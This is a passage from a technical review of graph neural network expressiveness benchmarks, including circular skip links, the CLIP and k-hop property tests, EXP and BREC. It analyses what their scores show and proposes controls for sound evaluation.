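     0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10           0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10
 0   . # # . . . . . . # #        0   . # . # . . . . # . #
 1   # . # # . . . . . . #        1   # . # . # . . . . # .
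 2   # # . # # . . . . . .        2   . # . # . # . . . . #
 3   . # # . # # . . . . .        3   # . # . # . # . . . .
 4   . . # # . # # . . . .        4   . # . # . # . # . . .
 5   . . . # # . # # . . .        5   . . # . # . # . # . .
 6   . . . . # # . # # . .        6   . . . # . # . # . # .
 7   . . . . . # # . # # .        7   . . . . # . # . # . #
 8   . . . . . . # # . # #        8   # . . . . # . # . # .
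 9   # . . . . . . # # . #        9   . # . . . . # . # . #
10   # # . . . . . . # # .       10   # . # . . . . # . # .
```

The graph with skip length 2 has 11 triangles, one for each run of three consecutive nodes, while the graph with skip length 3 has none. But both graphs are four-regular, so no message-passing network with anonymous nodes can tell them apart.

The dataset uses 41 nodes and the skip lengths 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 16. It omits the other lengths because different skip lengths can give the same graph. For example, skip lengths 2 and 20 give the same graph with its nodes numbered differently. To get from one numbering to the other, each node's number is multiplied by 21 and replaced by the remainder after division by 41. Nodes that were 2 apart are then 42 apart, which is the same as 1, and nodes that were 1 apart are 21 apart, which is 20 in the other direction.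 The 19 skip lengths from 2 to 20 form nine such pairs, including 3 with 14 and 4 with 10, while 9 pairs with itself, which makes ten different graphs. According to Murphy and colleagues, 41 is the smallest number of nodes that gives ten.

The dataset contains ten graphs, each with a different skip length, and stores each one in 15 different node numberings, for 150 in all. The network has to name the skip length. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. A network that can only detect triangles would reach 20%, because only the graph with skip length 2 contains triangles and the network would have to guess among the other nine.

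Every graph in a test fold of this dataset is a copy of a training graph with its nodes renumbered. These copies are all the same input to a permutation-invariant network, so *Improving Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) trained on just ten graphs, one per class. It evaluated on all 150 because its network was partly random.

### The scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations where the papers report them. Rows from different tests are not directly comparable because the tests use different graphs.

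| Test and network | Connectivity | Bipartiteness | Triangle-freeness | Planarity | Circular skip links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP tests** | | | | | |
| GIN | 55.2 ± 4.4 | 53.1 ± 4.7 | 50.7 ± 6.1 | – | 10.0 ± 0.0 |
| Relational pooling, 1 permutation | 66.1 ± 5.2 | 66.0 ± 5.1 | 63.0 ± 3.6 | – | 20.0 ± 7.0 |
| Relational pooling, 16 permutations | 83.3 ± 7.9 | 64.9 ± 4.1 | 65.7 ± 3.3 | – | 37.6 ± 12.9 |
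| CLIP, no colouring | 56.5 ± 4.0 | 55.4 ± 5.7 | 59.6 ± 3.8 | – | 10.0 ± 0.0 |
| CLIP, 1 colouring | 73.3 ± 2.2 | 63.3 ± 1.9 | 63.5 ± 7.3 | – | 61.9 ± 11.9 |
| CLIP, 16 colourings | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.2 ± 0.9 | 94.2 ± 3.4 | – | 90.8 ± 6.8 |
| ***k*-hop tests** | | | | | |
| Standard network, 2 layers | 55.0 ± 5.3 | 53.8 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 7.4 | – | – |
| Standard network, 3 layers | 56.2 ± 2.3 | 58.1 ± 2.1 | 55.9 ± 4.4 | – | – |
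| ChebNet, order 2 | 56.4 ± 7.8 | 50.3 ± 1.2 | 53.1 ± 6.4 | – | – |
| ChebNet, order 3 | 57.6 ± 3.8 | 52.0 ± 3.6 | 54.8 ± 7.1 | – | – |
| ARMA, depth 2 | 55.6 ± 5.6 | 54.5 ± 4.6 | 53.0 ± 3.2 | – | – |
| ARMA, depth 3 | 55.6 ± 5.7 | 53.9 ± 3.2 | 54.3 ± 5.8 | – | – |
| 2-hop network | 81.2 ± 5.2 | 84.7 ± 1.7 | 84.1 ± 2.1 | – | – |
| 3-hop network | 94.8 ± 3.4 | 91.1 ± 2.8 | 82.5 ± 5.3 | – | – |
| **PF-GNN tests** | | | | | |
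| GIN | 62.4 | 55.7 | – | 50.5 | 10.0 ± 0.0 |
| PF-GNN | 97.5 | 99.1 | – | 98.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

The versions of CLIP give the clearest comparison because they share one architecture and differ only in the colours. Without colours, CLIP did about as well as GIN on connectivity and bipartiteness. A single random colouring helped somewhat on every test, and 16 colourings raised the scores on the three properties to between 94% and 100%.

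Dasoulas and colleagues say that relational pooling also improved with more permutations, but in their bipartiteness test it scored 66.0% with one permutation and 64.9% with 16.

ChebNet and ARMA collect information from several steps away in a single layer by applying a filter built from the graph's adjacency matrix. On a regular graph whose nodes have identical features, this filter gives every node the same value, as message passing does. The longer reach therefore cannot be enough on such graphs, though Nikolentzos and colleagues had thought beforehand that it might be.

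The *k*-hop networks did much better but stayed well short of 100%. For example, one step is enough in theory to detect triangles, yet the 2-hop network reached 84.1% and the 3-hop network 82.5%. On the other two properties, the 3-hop network scored higher than the 2-hop network.

For circular skip links, the row for 16 permutations needs a correction, because its mean, spread, maximum and minimum are exactly those that Murphy and colleagues had published, and they averaged over five permutations when testing, not 16. They also numbered the 41 nodes modulo 10, giving them only ten different identifiers, because this made learning easier. Their scores averaged 37.6% and ranged from 10.0% to 53.3% across runs.

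Scores on this test also vary between papers. Dasoulas and colleagues list a maximum of 80% for Ring-GNN, the network based on matrix addition and multiplication, while Dupty and colleagues list 10% for every run. They took these figures from different earlier experiments. For PF-GNN, Dupty and colleagues report 100% with eight particles and three marking steps in one experiment, but 95% with the same settings in another. With only one marking step, PF-GNN never scored above 60%, regardless of the number of particles.

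*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (2020) adopted the dataset with a stricter protocol, using 20 random initialisations on each of five folds and reporting the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of all 100 scores. Under this protocol, a network with the power of folklore 2-WL averaged 97.8%, although its worst run scored 30%. The test has since become easy. *Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small network that computes extra node features and adds them up to a single number per graph. Even with random, untrained weights, this network gives each of the ten classes a different number, so a simple classifier on top reaches 100%.

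### From training runs to reported scores

Ten-fold cross-validation splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part once, after training on the other nine. The reported score is the mean of the ten results, and the figure after ± is their standard deviation. With 1,000 graphs, each part has 100, and random guessing would give a standard deviation of 5 points, about what GIN shows in the CLIP tests.

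Dasoulas and colleagues trained each network for 400 passes through the data, with early stopping. They tried three hidden layer sizes (16, 32 and 64 units), four depths (1, 2, 3 and 5 layers) and two batch sizes, which gave GIN 24 combinations. Relational pooling also had six options for the number of identifiers. For circular skip links, they used only 16 hidden units, to match the earlier experiments. They reported the best cross-validated mean among all settings.

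This procedure raises scores slightly because it uses the same folds to choose the settings and to measure the result. For a network that only guesses, the mean score over 1,000 graphs has a standard error of 1.6 points. If 24 such means vary independently, the best of them is about 53% on average, so a score of 53% is what one would expect from guessing. The effect is far too small to explain CLIP's score of 99%.

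Nikolentzos and colleagues also used ten folds and chose among the same three hidden sizes, but trained for only 100 passes. Their *k*-hop, ChebNet and ARMA networks each had a single layer. For the real-world datasets, they set aside part of each training fold to choose when to stop training, but they don't mention doing this for the synthetic ones.

On four-regular graphs with identical features, their standard networks give all 800 graphs the same output, up to rounding errors, so within a fold each network must put every graph in one class. If a network chose the same class in all ten folds, its mean accuracy would be exactly 50%, but the three-layer network scored 58.1% on bipartiteness. The most likely explanation is that the folds were not perfectly balanced and that the choice of settings or stopping point favoured the more common class in each test fold. In the circular skip link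 test, where Murphy and colleagues balanced the folds, GIN scored exactly 10.0% with no spread.

Dupty and colleagues used one fixed split and reported no standard deviations for their three properties. The test set had 40 graphs, so each graph counts for 2.5 percentage points. Scores such as 98.7% and 99.1% are not multiples of 2.5, so they must be averages over several runs.

### Regular graphs and random graphs

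The most important difference between the tests is whether a message-passing network could have passed them. By the lemma about regular graphs, it could not pass a test whose graphs were all regular with the same size and degree, however it was trained. The *k*-hop tests and circular skip links were of this kind. The planarity test of Dupty and colleagues was too if all its graphs had the same degree, which would fit GIN's score of 50.5%.

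There is no such guarantee for random graphs, because pairs with equal colour counts are rare. In the CLIP connectivity test, nearly every disconnected graph has different colour counts from every connected graph.

To see why, suppose colour refinement has stopped on one of the disconnected graphs, and a node in one piece has the same colour as a node in the other. Their neighbours then have matching colours, as do their neighbours' neighbours, and so on, so both pieces contain the same colours. The proportions also match. For example, if every red node has two blue neighbours and every blue node has three red ones, each piece must have three red nodes for every two blue ones. Since both pieces have ten nodes, they have equally many nodes of each colour, and therefore equally many edges.

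Two independent random pieces have the same number of edges only about one time in twelve. Otherwise, they share no colours, and any graph with the same colour counts must also be disconnected, because no node with a colour from the first piece can have a neighbour with a colour from the second. A message-passing network with enough layers can therefore distinguish at least eleven in twelve of these disconnected graphs from all connected ones, so the colour-refinement limit does not explain GIN's score of 55.2%.

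This accuracy is close to what counting edges would give. The disconnected graphs have about 45 edges on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 5, and the connected ones average one more. The best rule based on this difference alone is correct about 54% of the time.

The scores on the triangle-freeness test are harder to explain. The triangle-free graphs have about 17 edges, and roughly one in seven possible new edges would complete a triangle. The published procedure adds random edges until a triangle appears, which should take about five edges on average. By a rough calculation, counting edges would then give the right answer about three times in four. GIN scored 50.7%, and relational pooling with 16 permutations reached only 65.7%. Either the graphs had fewer extra edges than the procedure implies, or the models failed to learn the simple difference in edge counts.

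## What does a low or a high score prove?

A low score shows a limit on a network's expressive power only if no choice of weights could have done better on the same graphs. This is true of the *k*-hop tests and the circular skip links, whose graphs are regular, but not of the random graphs in the CLIP tests. Some message-passing network could classify nearly all of those random graphs correctly for connectivity and bipartiteness, so GIN scored low there because it failed to learn these properties. A high score shows that a network succeeds on graphs made in the same way as the test graphs, but the network may still fail on other graphs, even ones of the same size.

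### Low scores on random graphs

Counting edges is enough to separate each graph in CLIP's data from its twin. This alone does not give a rule for new graphs, because a disconnected graph with 46 edges might have the same colour counts as some connected graph with 46 edges.

For connectivity, such coincidences are rare. At least eleven in twelve of the disconnected graphs share their colour counts with no connected graph at all. With enough layers and suitable weights, a message-passing network could call exactly these graphs disconnected and all others connected. Its accuracy would be at least

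$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\tfrac{11}{12}\Big)\approx 95.8\%,$$

while GIN scored 55.2%. Dasoulas and colleagues do not give this bound or the one below, but both follow from their recipes.

A similar argument works for bipartiteness. Suppose colour refinement has stopped on a connected bipartite graph whose two groups have no colour in common. Every node's neighbours then have only the other group's colours. The same holds in any graph with the same colour counts, so that graph is bipartite too.

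The argument fails only if the groups share a colour, in which case they share all of them, as with the two pieces in the connectivity test. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the numbers of nodes of colour *i* in the two groups, and let $d_{ij}$ be the number of neighbours of colour *j* that a node of colour *i* has. Counting the edges between two colours from either end gives

$$a_i d_{ij} = b_j d_{ji}, \qquad b_i d_{ij} = a_j d_{ji}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{a_i}{b_i} = \frac{b_j}{a_j}.$$

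The colours at the two ends of any edge therefore have inverse ratios *a*/*b*. The ratio is ρ for every colour in the first group and 1/ρ for every colour in the second. A colour shared by both groups must have both values, so ρ = 1, and every colour occurs equally often in the two groups. The groups must therefore have the same size and the same list of degrees. For two random groups of ten nodes, this happens in roughly one graph in fifty, so a message-passing network could reach about 99% on this test, where GIN scored 53.1%.

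*Random Graph Isomorphism* (Babai, Erdős and Selkow, 1980) showed that in almost all graphs on *n* nodes, the *n*<sup>0.15</sup> largest degrees are all different. The first round of colour refinement therefore gives each of these high-degree nodes its own colour, and the second can identify the other nodes by which high-degree nodes they neighbour. After a third round, the graph's colours differ from those of every non-isomorphic graph. For random graphs with edge probability *p* = 1/2, the survey *Logical complexity of graphs* (2010) reports that two rounds give every node its own colour with probability above 1 − *n*<sup>−1/7</sup>. By a later theorem of Babai and Kučera, three rounds do so with probability above 1 − 2<sup>−*cn*</sup> for some constant *c* > 0.

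Both statements hold only for large enough *n*, and 20 nodes is small. At *n* = 20, *n*<sup>0.15</sup> is about 1.6, and the first bound would guarantee success in only 35% of graphs. Sparse graphs also needed separate treatment, which *Canonical labeling of sparse random graphs* (2024) completed. In the triangle-freeness data, where *p* = 0.1, about three of the 20 nodes have no edges and so share a colour. The theorem explains why colour refinement rarely fails on large random graphs, but the bounds of 96% and 99% for the CLIP tests come from the direct arguments.

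The first term in Ayday and colleagues' error bound is the lowest error that any weights can achieve. Here that term is at most about 4 percentage points for connectivity and 1 for bipartiteness. GIN's error was about 45% on connectivity and 47% on bipartiteness, so nearly all of it came from limited data, poor training or too small a network.

The difference between two graphs may also be hard to learn, even when a network is able to separate them. Morris and colleagues criticise theories based on isomorphism for giving only a yes or no answer rather than measuring how similar two graphs are. Paired graphs in the connectivity test differ by one edge in about 45, so a network may give them almost the same vector. Xu and colleagues left it to future work to study how well GIN trains and generalises.

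### What counting edges achieves

Dasoulas and colleagues do not report how well a classifier would do if it saw only the number of edges, but one can derive the estimate of about 54% for connectivity exactly from their recipe. Two pieces of ten nodes have 90 possible edges, each present with probability 1/2, and the connected twin has one more. (Discarding pieces that are not connected hardly changes the distribution.)

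Suppose the classifier calls a graph disconnected if it has at most *k* edges. Let *X* be the number of edges in a disconnected graph, so its twin has *X* + 1. If *X* is below *k*, the classifier calls both graphs disconnected, and if *X* is above *k*, it calls both connected. Either way, it is right about one of them. It is right about both only when *X* = *k*. Its accuracy is therefore 1/2 plus half the probability that *X* = *k*, which is largest at *k* = 45:

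$$\frac12+\frac12\binom{90}{45}2^{-90}\approx 54.2\%.$$

No other rule based on the number of edges does better, because the binomial probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. For bipartiteness, two groups of ten nodes have 100 possible edges between them, and the same calculation gives 54.0%.

GIN's two mean scores each have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and both are within one standard error of the edge-counting baseline. They are also near the 53% that guessing would give after choosing the best of 24 settings, so GIN may have learned to count edges or learned nothing. With 16 colourings, CLIP scored above 99% on both tests, so it must have learned more than the number of edges.

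For triangle-freeness, the estimate that counting edges classifies about three in four graphs correctly assumes that each added edge is equally likely to join any two nodes that don't already share one, and that the edge counts in both classes are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. If both assumptions hold, GIN failed to detect a difference in edge counts that one layer and a sum readout are enough to detect.

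### Scores above chance on regular graphs

A score above chance does not prove that a network can tell the graphs apart. In the *k*-hop tests, one standard network scored 58.1% on graphs it cannot distinguish. Unbalanced folds and a favourable stopping point are the most likely explanation, but they may not account for the whole excess.

If each fold contains 40 graphs of each class, a network that gives all 800 graphs the same answer scores exactly 50% in every fold, with a standard deviation of zero. Nikolentzos and colleagues report standard deviations between 2.1 and 7.4 points for their standard networks, so either the folds were unbalanced or the graphs differed in some unintended way.

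If the graphs were divided into folds at random, the share of one class in a test fold of 80 graphs would differ from one half by 4.2 percentage points on average. Because the dataset is balanced, the class that is more common in the training folds is less common in the test fold. A network that always predicted the more common training class would therefore score about 46%. Its score would rise above 50% only if results were selected by their accuracy on the test fold, for example by reporting the epoch with the best test accuracy. If this always selected the class that is more common in the test fold, the mean over ten folds would be about 54%, with a standard error of one percentage point.

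This could account for most of the reported scores, but 58.1% is about four standard errors higher. Trying three hidden sizes would not raise the score if the folds stayed the same, because the network already predicts the more common class in every fold. If each size had new folds, choosing the best result would add about one point. The score could also be higher because the generator left a few graphs not quite regular. Nikolentzos and colleagues do not say how they balanced the folds or which epoch they reported, so the cause is unknown.

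A small mistake, such as a stray feature on a single node, could make an impossible test on regular graphs solvable. *Canonical labelling of random regular graphs* (2026) proves that colour refinement almost always gives every node of a large random regular graph its own colour if the starting colours are not all the same. The theorem requires the degree to grow with the graph, but the authors expect it to also hold for fixed degrees of 3 or more.

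In *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in the two classes and is not distorted when one class is larger. A network that always gives the same answer is right about all of one class and none of the other, so it scores 50% however unequal the classes are. Their task was to find bridges, which are edges whose removal cuts a connected piece in two. A network with identical starting features and maximum aggregation gave every edge the same score, so its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%.

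### What a high score leaves open

The 3-hop network scored 94.8% on connectivity on four-regular graphs with 60 nodes, but it cannot correctly classify all such graphs. One connected example is a ring of 60 nodes in which each node is also joined to the two nodes that are two places away. A disconnected example is two rings of 30 nodes with the same extra edges. In both graphs, the part within three steps of any node is the same strip of 13 nodes, so a 3-hop network gives both the same output, whatever its weights and number of layers.

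Both graphs would have been valid examples in the test, so the high score means that graphs like these were rare or absent. In a random four-regular graph, up to 53 nodes lie within three steps of a node. If the disconnected graphs had two pieces of 30 nodes each, the network could have recognised them by how few nodes it reached. That rule would wrongly classify the single ring of 60 nodes as disconnected.

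CLIP's connectivity test has a similar gap. Every connected graph in it consists of two ten-node pieces joined by a single edge. A network could get a perfect score by looking for an edge that is the only link between two halves of ten nodes. It would misclassify almost every random graph with 20 nodes and *p* = 1/2, since these graphs are connected but have no such edge. CLIP's score of 99.7% does not show whether the network learned this rule or a more general one.

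Even for graphs generated in the same way as the test graphs, a perfect score only bounds the network's error rate. A network that is wrong about a share ε of such graphs has probability (1 − ε)<sup>*N*</sup> of making no mistakes on *N* independent test graphs. This probability stays above 5% until ε reaches about 3/*N*. So a perfect score on 1,000 graphs is compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, and a perfect score on the 40 graphs of a PF-GNN test is compatible with an error rate of 7%.

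### Shortcuts for connectivity

Recent studies have found networks using such shortcuts. Several concern transformers, networks in which every position can exchange information directly with every other. These transformers receive numbered nodes, so the colour-refinement limit does not apply to them.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) tests whether a transformer can tell if a path leads from one node to another in a random directed graph with 24 nodes. A simple rule is to answer no if the first node has no outgoing edge or the second has no incoming edge, and yes otherwise. This rule never follows a path, but it is right about 82% of the time, while the trained transformer was right about 80% of the time. The paper also tests the transformer on graphs made only of cycles, where the two nodes lie either on opposite sides of one cycle or on two separate cycles. Node degrees don't reveal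 the answer in these graphs, and the tests confirmed that the transformer relied on degrees.

A model can still rely on the shortcut when its score is almost perfect. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 nodes and *p* = 0.08. The transformers had to predict whether a path joins each pair of nodes, and a graph counted as correct only if every pair was right. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on new graphs of the same kind but fell almost to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques. Adding layers and searching through many training settings did not help.

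Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve connectivity on all graphs whose connected pieces have a diameter of at most 3<sup>*L*</sup>. With two layers the limit is 9, the diameter of a ten-node chain, so the architecture was not the obstacle. Under suitable assumptions, the weights of this transformer split into two parts. One follows paths by computing powers of the adjacency matrix, and the other treats two high-degree nodes as connected. Training graphs with a diameter above the limit strengthen the second part, because the first cannot follow such long paths.

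This analysis suggested removing those graphs from the training data. Standard two-layer transformers trained without them generalised to the chains and also did better on the cliques. But the remaining graphs must not be too easy. A one-layer model, whose limit is 3, solved chains of two nodes but not chains of three when trained only on graphs of diameter up to 2.

Graph neural networks also learn shortcuts. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) describes a dataset of handwritten digits represented as graphs, where each node is a patch of the image. The colour of the rightmost patches correlates with the digit. Networks trained on these graphs score very well, but their accuracy drops to nearly random when the colour is removed.

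Other shortcuts give correct answers even on unfamiliar test graphs. *MINAR* (2026) introduces a method for finding which connections in a trained network carry out a computation. It applies the method to a graph neural network trained both to find shortest paths and to decide which nodes a given node can reach. On the second task, 11 of the network's 18,432 connections were enough to reach 98.3% accuracy. The network decided whether a node was reachable by checking whether its own estimate of the shortest-path distance was below a threshold, not by a separate search. Even a large test set from a different distribution did not reveal this shortcut. The shortcut should fail on graphs with edges so long that the distance to a reachable node exceeds the threshold.

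### Scores on larger graphs

A network that has learned a property should also recognise it in graphs larger than those it was trained on. The evidence that networks do this is mixed, and there are also theoretical limits.

In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures to count triangles in graphs with 50 to 200 nodes. Three of them, GIN, the graph transformer GPS and Neural Sheaf Diffusion, did well on new graphs of this size. GIN failed on graphs with 250 to 400 nodes and on graphs with 550 to 700 nodes, while GPS stayed accurate on both. Neural Sheaf Diffusion still did well on graphs with 250 to 400 nodes but ran out of memory on the larger ones. GIN's good score on the smallest graphs may have come from quantities that merely correlate with the number of triangles, such as the degrees.

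Random features gave better results on a related task. Nerem and colleagues used a GIN with random starting features, trained on three-regular graphs of 20 nodes to predict which nodes lie on a triangle. On graphs of 100 nodes, it ranked a node on a triangle above a node on none about 94% of the time. In their bridge task, the networks gave each node a random colour from a fixed palette and averaged over 16 runs. Trained on graphs of 16 or 32 nodes, they still found bridges in graphs of 512, and larger palettes gave better results. But each network only had to find bridges that cut off a piece of one fixed size, between four and six nodes. Both tasks depend on a small part of the graph, so success on them does not show that a network can check connectivity in graphs of any size.

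Nerem and colleagues also proved that universality on graphs up to a fixed size does not carry over to all sizes at once. Their result covers networks whose sensitivity to small changes in the random features does not grow with the graph, including common ones with mean or maximum aggregation and a mean readout. In these networks, a fixed number of colours can replace the continuous random features at every graph size, with an error as small as one likes. The networks' expressive power therefore depends on what a fixed number of colours can distinguish.

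Their counterexamples contain many copies of the six-node ring and of the two triangles. If all the nodes in one copy of each happen to get the same colour, colour refinement can no longer separate those two copies. With two colours, the six nodes of a given ring all match in one run out of 32. The copies are linked in such a way that confusing any one pair hides the difference between the complete graphs. As the number of pairs grows, a run that confuses none of them becomes exponentially rare. For graphs with *n* nodes and *q* colours, the required number of runs is

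$$s=\exp\!\Big(\Omega\Big(\frac{n}{q^{10}}\Big)\Big).$$

Folklore 2-WL separates the same graphs without random colours. A network that draws random colours from a fixed palette over a fixed number of runs may separate small graphs of this kind but fail on large ones.

### Controls for a sound test

Five controls would make the scores of a property test much easier to interpret:

- **A blind baseline.** The test should include a network that provably cannot separate the classes, such as GIN on regular graphs with identical features. If it scores above 50%, the data or the evaluation contains a mistake. The folds should contain both classes in equal numbers, or the authors should report balanced accuracy.
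- **An edge-count baseline.** A simple classifier that sees only the number of edges shows how much of a score needs no further knowledge of the graph. Versions that see the degrees or the number of triangles would catch other shortcuts, including the rule that scored 82% on random directed graphs.
- **Training accuracy.** If a network does badly even on its training graphs, although colour refinement separates them, the cause is poor training or too small a network. If it fits those graphs but fails on new ones, it has not generalised. For their property tests, Dasoulas and colleagues and Nikolentzos and colleagues report only test accuracy.
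- **A held-out test set.** Researchers should choose the architecture, the training settings and the stopping point on separate validation graphs, and use the test graphs only once. A graph and its twin belong on the same side of the split.
- **Larger test graphs.** Wittig and colleagues, for example, tested shortest-path networks on graphs of 64 and 1,024 nodes. The larger graphs should include some from a different recipe, such as long chains, separate cliques or rings with extra edges, because a shortcut that works on small random graphs may also work on large ones.

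## How do later tests separate telling graphs apart from learning?

Later tests use graphs for which theory already establishes which networks can tell them apart. If a network can tell the graphs apart in theory but fails in practice, the cause must be its training or how it generalises. EXP, from 2020, does this with labelled pairs of graphs. BREC, from 2023, drops the labels and only checks whether a trained network gives two particular graphs different outputs. Other tests use graph properties again, but different ones, such as whether removing a single node splits a graph.

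### EXP and CEXP

*The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020) introduces EXP, a dataset in which each graph encodes a logical formula. The network has to predict whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. For example, "(*x* or *y*) and not *x*" is satisfiable, because *x* can be false and *y* true, but "*x* and not *x*" is not.

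The dataset has 600 pairs of graphs, and each graph represents a formula. One formula in each pair is satisfiable and the other is not. Colour refinement cannot separate the two graphs, but folklore 2-WL can. The graphs share the same padding and differ only in a small core, which determines whether the formula is satisfiable. An ordinary message-passing network gives both graphs the same answer whatever its weights, so it classifies exactly one graph in each pair correctly and scores 50%.

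| Network | Power in theory | Accuracy on EXP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | at most colour refinement | 50 (guaranteed) |
| The same with random starting features | universal | 96.6 to 98.0 |
| PPGN, the provably powerful graph network | folklore 2-WL | 50.0 |
| Network on connected triples of nodes | weaker than folklore 2-WL | 50.0 |
| Network on all triples of nodes | folklore 2-WL | 99.7 |

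The two more powerful networks that scored 50% failed for different reasons. The network on connected triples ignores any three nodes that are not connected, and the cores differ only in those triples, so no training could have helped it. PPGN is powerful enough to separate every pair, but Abboud and colleagues could not get it above 50% even on its training graphs, however they tuned it. They suspected that it needed many more examples.

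A year later, *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reported that PPGN separates all 600 pairs without any training, and that a trained PPGN classifies EXP with 100% accuracy. The earlier 50% was therefore a failure of one training set-up. In the same experiments, ChebNet separated every pair whose graphs differ in their largest eigenvalue, a number computed from the whole graph. Only 71 of the 600 pairs have the same largest eigenvalue. ChebNet's filters had not helped on the regular graphs of the *k*-hop tests, but EXP contains no regular graphs.

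The networks with random features learned more slowly than the network on all triples, needing more than 100 passes through the data instead of about 10. They must also learn to ignore which random numbers they were given, but they need far less memory. For a graph of 50 nodes with 64 components per vector, they store 50 · 64 = 3,200 numbers, while the other network stores 19,600 · 64 = 1,254,400 numbers for the 19,600 triples.

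CEXP mixes hard pairs with easy ones. Abboud and colleagues generated another 600 pairs and changed the satisfiable graph in 300 of them so that it differs from its partner by a few added edges, which lets colour refinement separate the two. A message-passing network could now reach 75% accuracy by classifying all the graphs in the changed pairs correctly and half the graphs in the unchanged pairs.

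The plain network had trouble learning even the changed half. Abboud and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged half, because the two kinds of pair look very similar and training kept pushing the network to fit differences it cannot represent. A limit on expressive power can thus also impair learning on graphs within that limit. A network with fully random features reached 91% on the unchanged half but stayed below 60% on the changed one, because the random features had replaced the information about which nodes stand for variables and which for "or". When only half of each starting vector was random, the network learned both halves perfectly.

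### BREC: one network for each pair

EXP is no longer a demanding test. Wang and Zhang (2023) found in *Towards Better Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness with BREC Dataset* that EXP's 600 pairs contain only three substantially different pairs of cores. A network therefore has only three differences to learn, and most recent networks score nearly 100%. They also criticised SR25, a set of 15 strongly regular graphs with 25 nodes each. Folklore 2-WL cannot separate any two of these graphs, so most networks identify the right graph one time in 15, a few stronger ones always do, and hardly any score in between.

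Their own dataset, BREC, consists of 800 different graphs with 10 to 198 nodes, arranged in 400 pairs. Colour refinement fails on all of them. The pairs come in four categories:

- **Basic** (60 pairs): irregular graphs of ten nodes, found by exhaustive search.
- **Regular** (140 pairs): 50 pairs of ordinary regular graphs, 50 of strongly regular graphs, and 40 with still more uniform structure. Folklore 2-WL separates only the first 50.
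- **Extension** (100 pairs): graphs that fall between colour refinement and folklore 2-WL in difficulty.
- **CFI** (100 pairs): graphs from a construction by Cai, Fürer and Immerman, which can defeat any given level of the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy. Folklore 2-WL separates 60 pairs, folklore 3-WL another 20, and the last 20 defeat both.

For each pair of graphs, Wang and Zhang train a new network to push the two output vectors apart, until the cosine of the angle between them is at most zero. They use no labels and no unseen graphs. They then have to decide whether the remaining difference is real, because rounding errors alone can give two copies of the same graph slightly different outputs. This happens because renumbering the nodes changes the order in which a computer adds numbers. A fixed threshold, such as 0.0001, may be too strict for one pair and too lenient for another.

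Instead they measure the difference against the network's own noise. They make *q* randomly renumbered copies of each graph, *G*₁ to *G*<sub>*q*</sub> and *H*₁ to *H*<sub>*q*</sub>, and compute the differences $d_i = f(G_i) - f(H_i)$. With $\bar d$ as the mean of these vectors and *S* as their sample covariance matrix, the test statistic is

$$T^2 = q\,\bar d^{\,\top} S^{-1}\, \bar d.$$

For outputs with a single component, this is the square of the familiar *t* statistic: a mean difference divided by its standard error. If the network cannot separate the graphs and the noise is Gaussian, *T*² exceeds

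$$\frac{(q-1)D}{q-D}\,F_{D,\,q-D}(\alpha)$$

with probability α, where *D* is the number of components and *F* is the critical value of an F-distribution. The pair counts as separated only if *T*² exceeds this threshold. As a second condition, the same calculation on two sets of copies of *G* must stay below it. This check catches cases in which numerical errors look like a difference. It also makes the test usable for networks with random features, whose noise is much larger.

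BREC trains the network on the same graphs that it has to separate, so the test does not measure generalisation. The result still depends on both expressive power and optimisation. Wang and Zhang (2024) call this result realised expressiveness in the later version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*.

### How far measured power falls short

The table shows the number of pairs that each method separates. The first row is an algorithm, and the others are networks.

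| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folklore 2-WL | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| GIN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graphormer, a transformer with shortest-path distances | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 |
| DropGNN, which leaves out random nodes | 52 | 41 | 82 | 2 | 177 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| GSN, with counts of small patterns | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 |
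| KP-GNN, with the edges inside larger neighbourhoods | 60 | 106 | 98 | 11 | 275 |
| I²-GNN, which marks a node and one neighbour | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| FloydNet on pairs | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| FloydNet on pairs, with KP-GNN's features | 60 | 106 | 100 | 60 | 326 |
| FloydNet on triples | 60 | 140 | 100 | 80 | 380 |
| FloydNet on groups of four | 60 | 140 | 100 | 99 | 399 |

PPGN separated 37 fewer pairs than folklore 2-WL, although the two have the same power in theory. All 37 are CFI pairs. These graphs are large, and folklore 2-WL needs many rounds to separate them, so PPGN needs many layers. Wang and Zhang found that adding layers did not always help. They attribute this to over-smoothing, in which the vectors become more alike as a network gets deeper. Similarly, for networks that use only a limited neighbourhood, a larger radius should never reduce their power, but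 in practice the best radius was often not the largest.

I²-GNN had the highest score of any network in the original study. It separated 11 more pairs than folklore 2-WL in total, but this does not make it the stronger method, because it separated 50 more regular pairs and 39 fewer CFI pairs. I²-GNN marks a node and one of its neighbours, which also separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, so its success on strongly regular graphs is no surprise.

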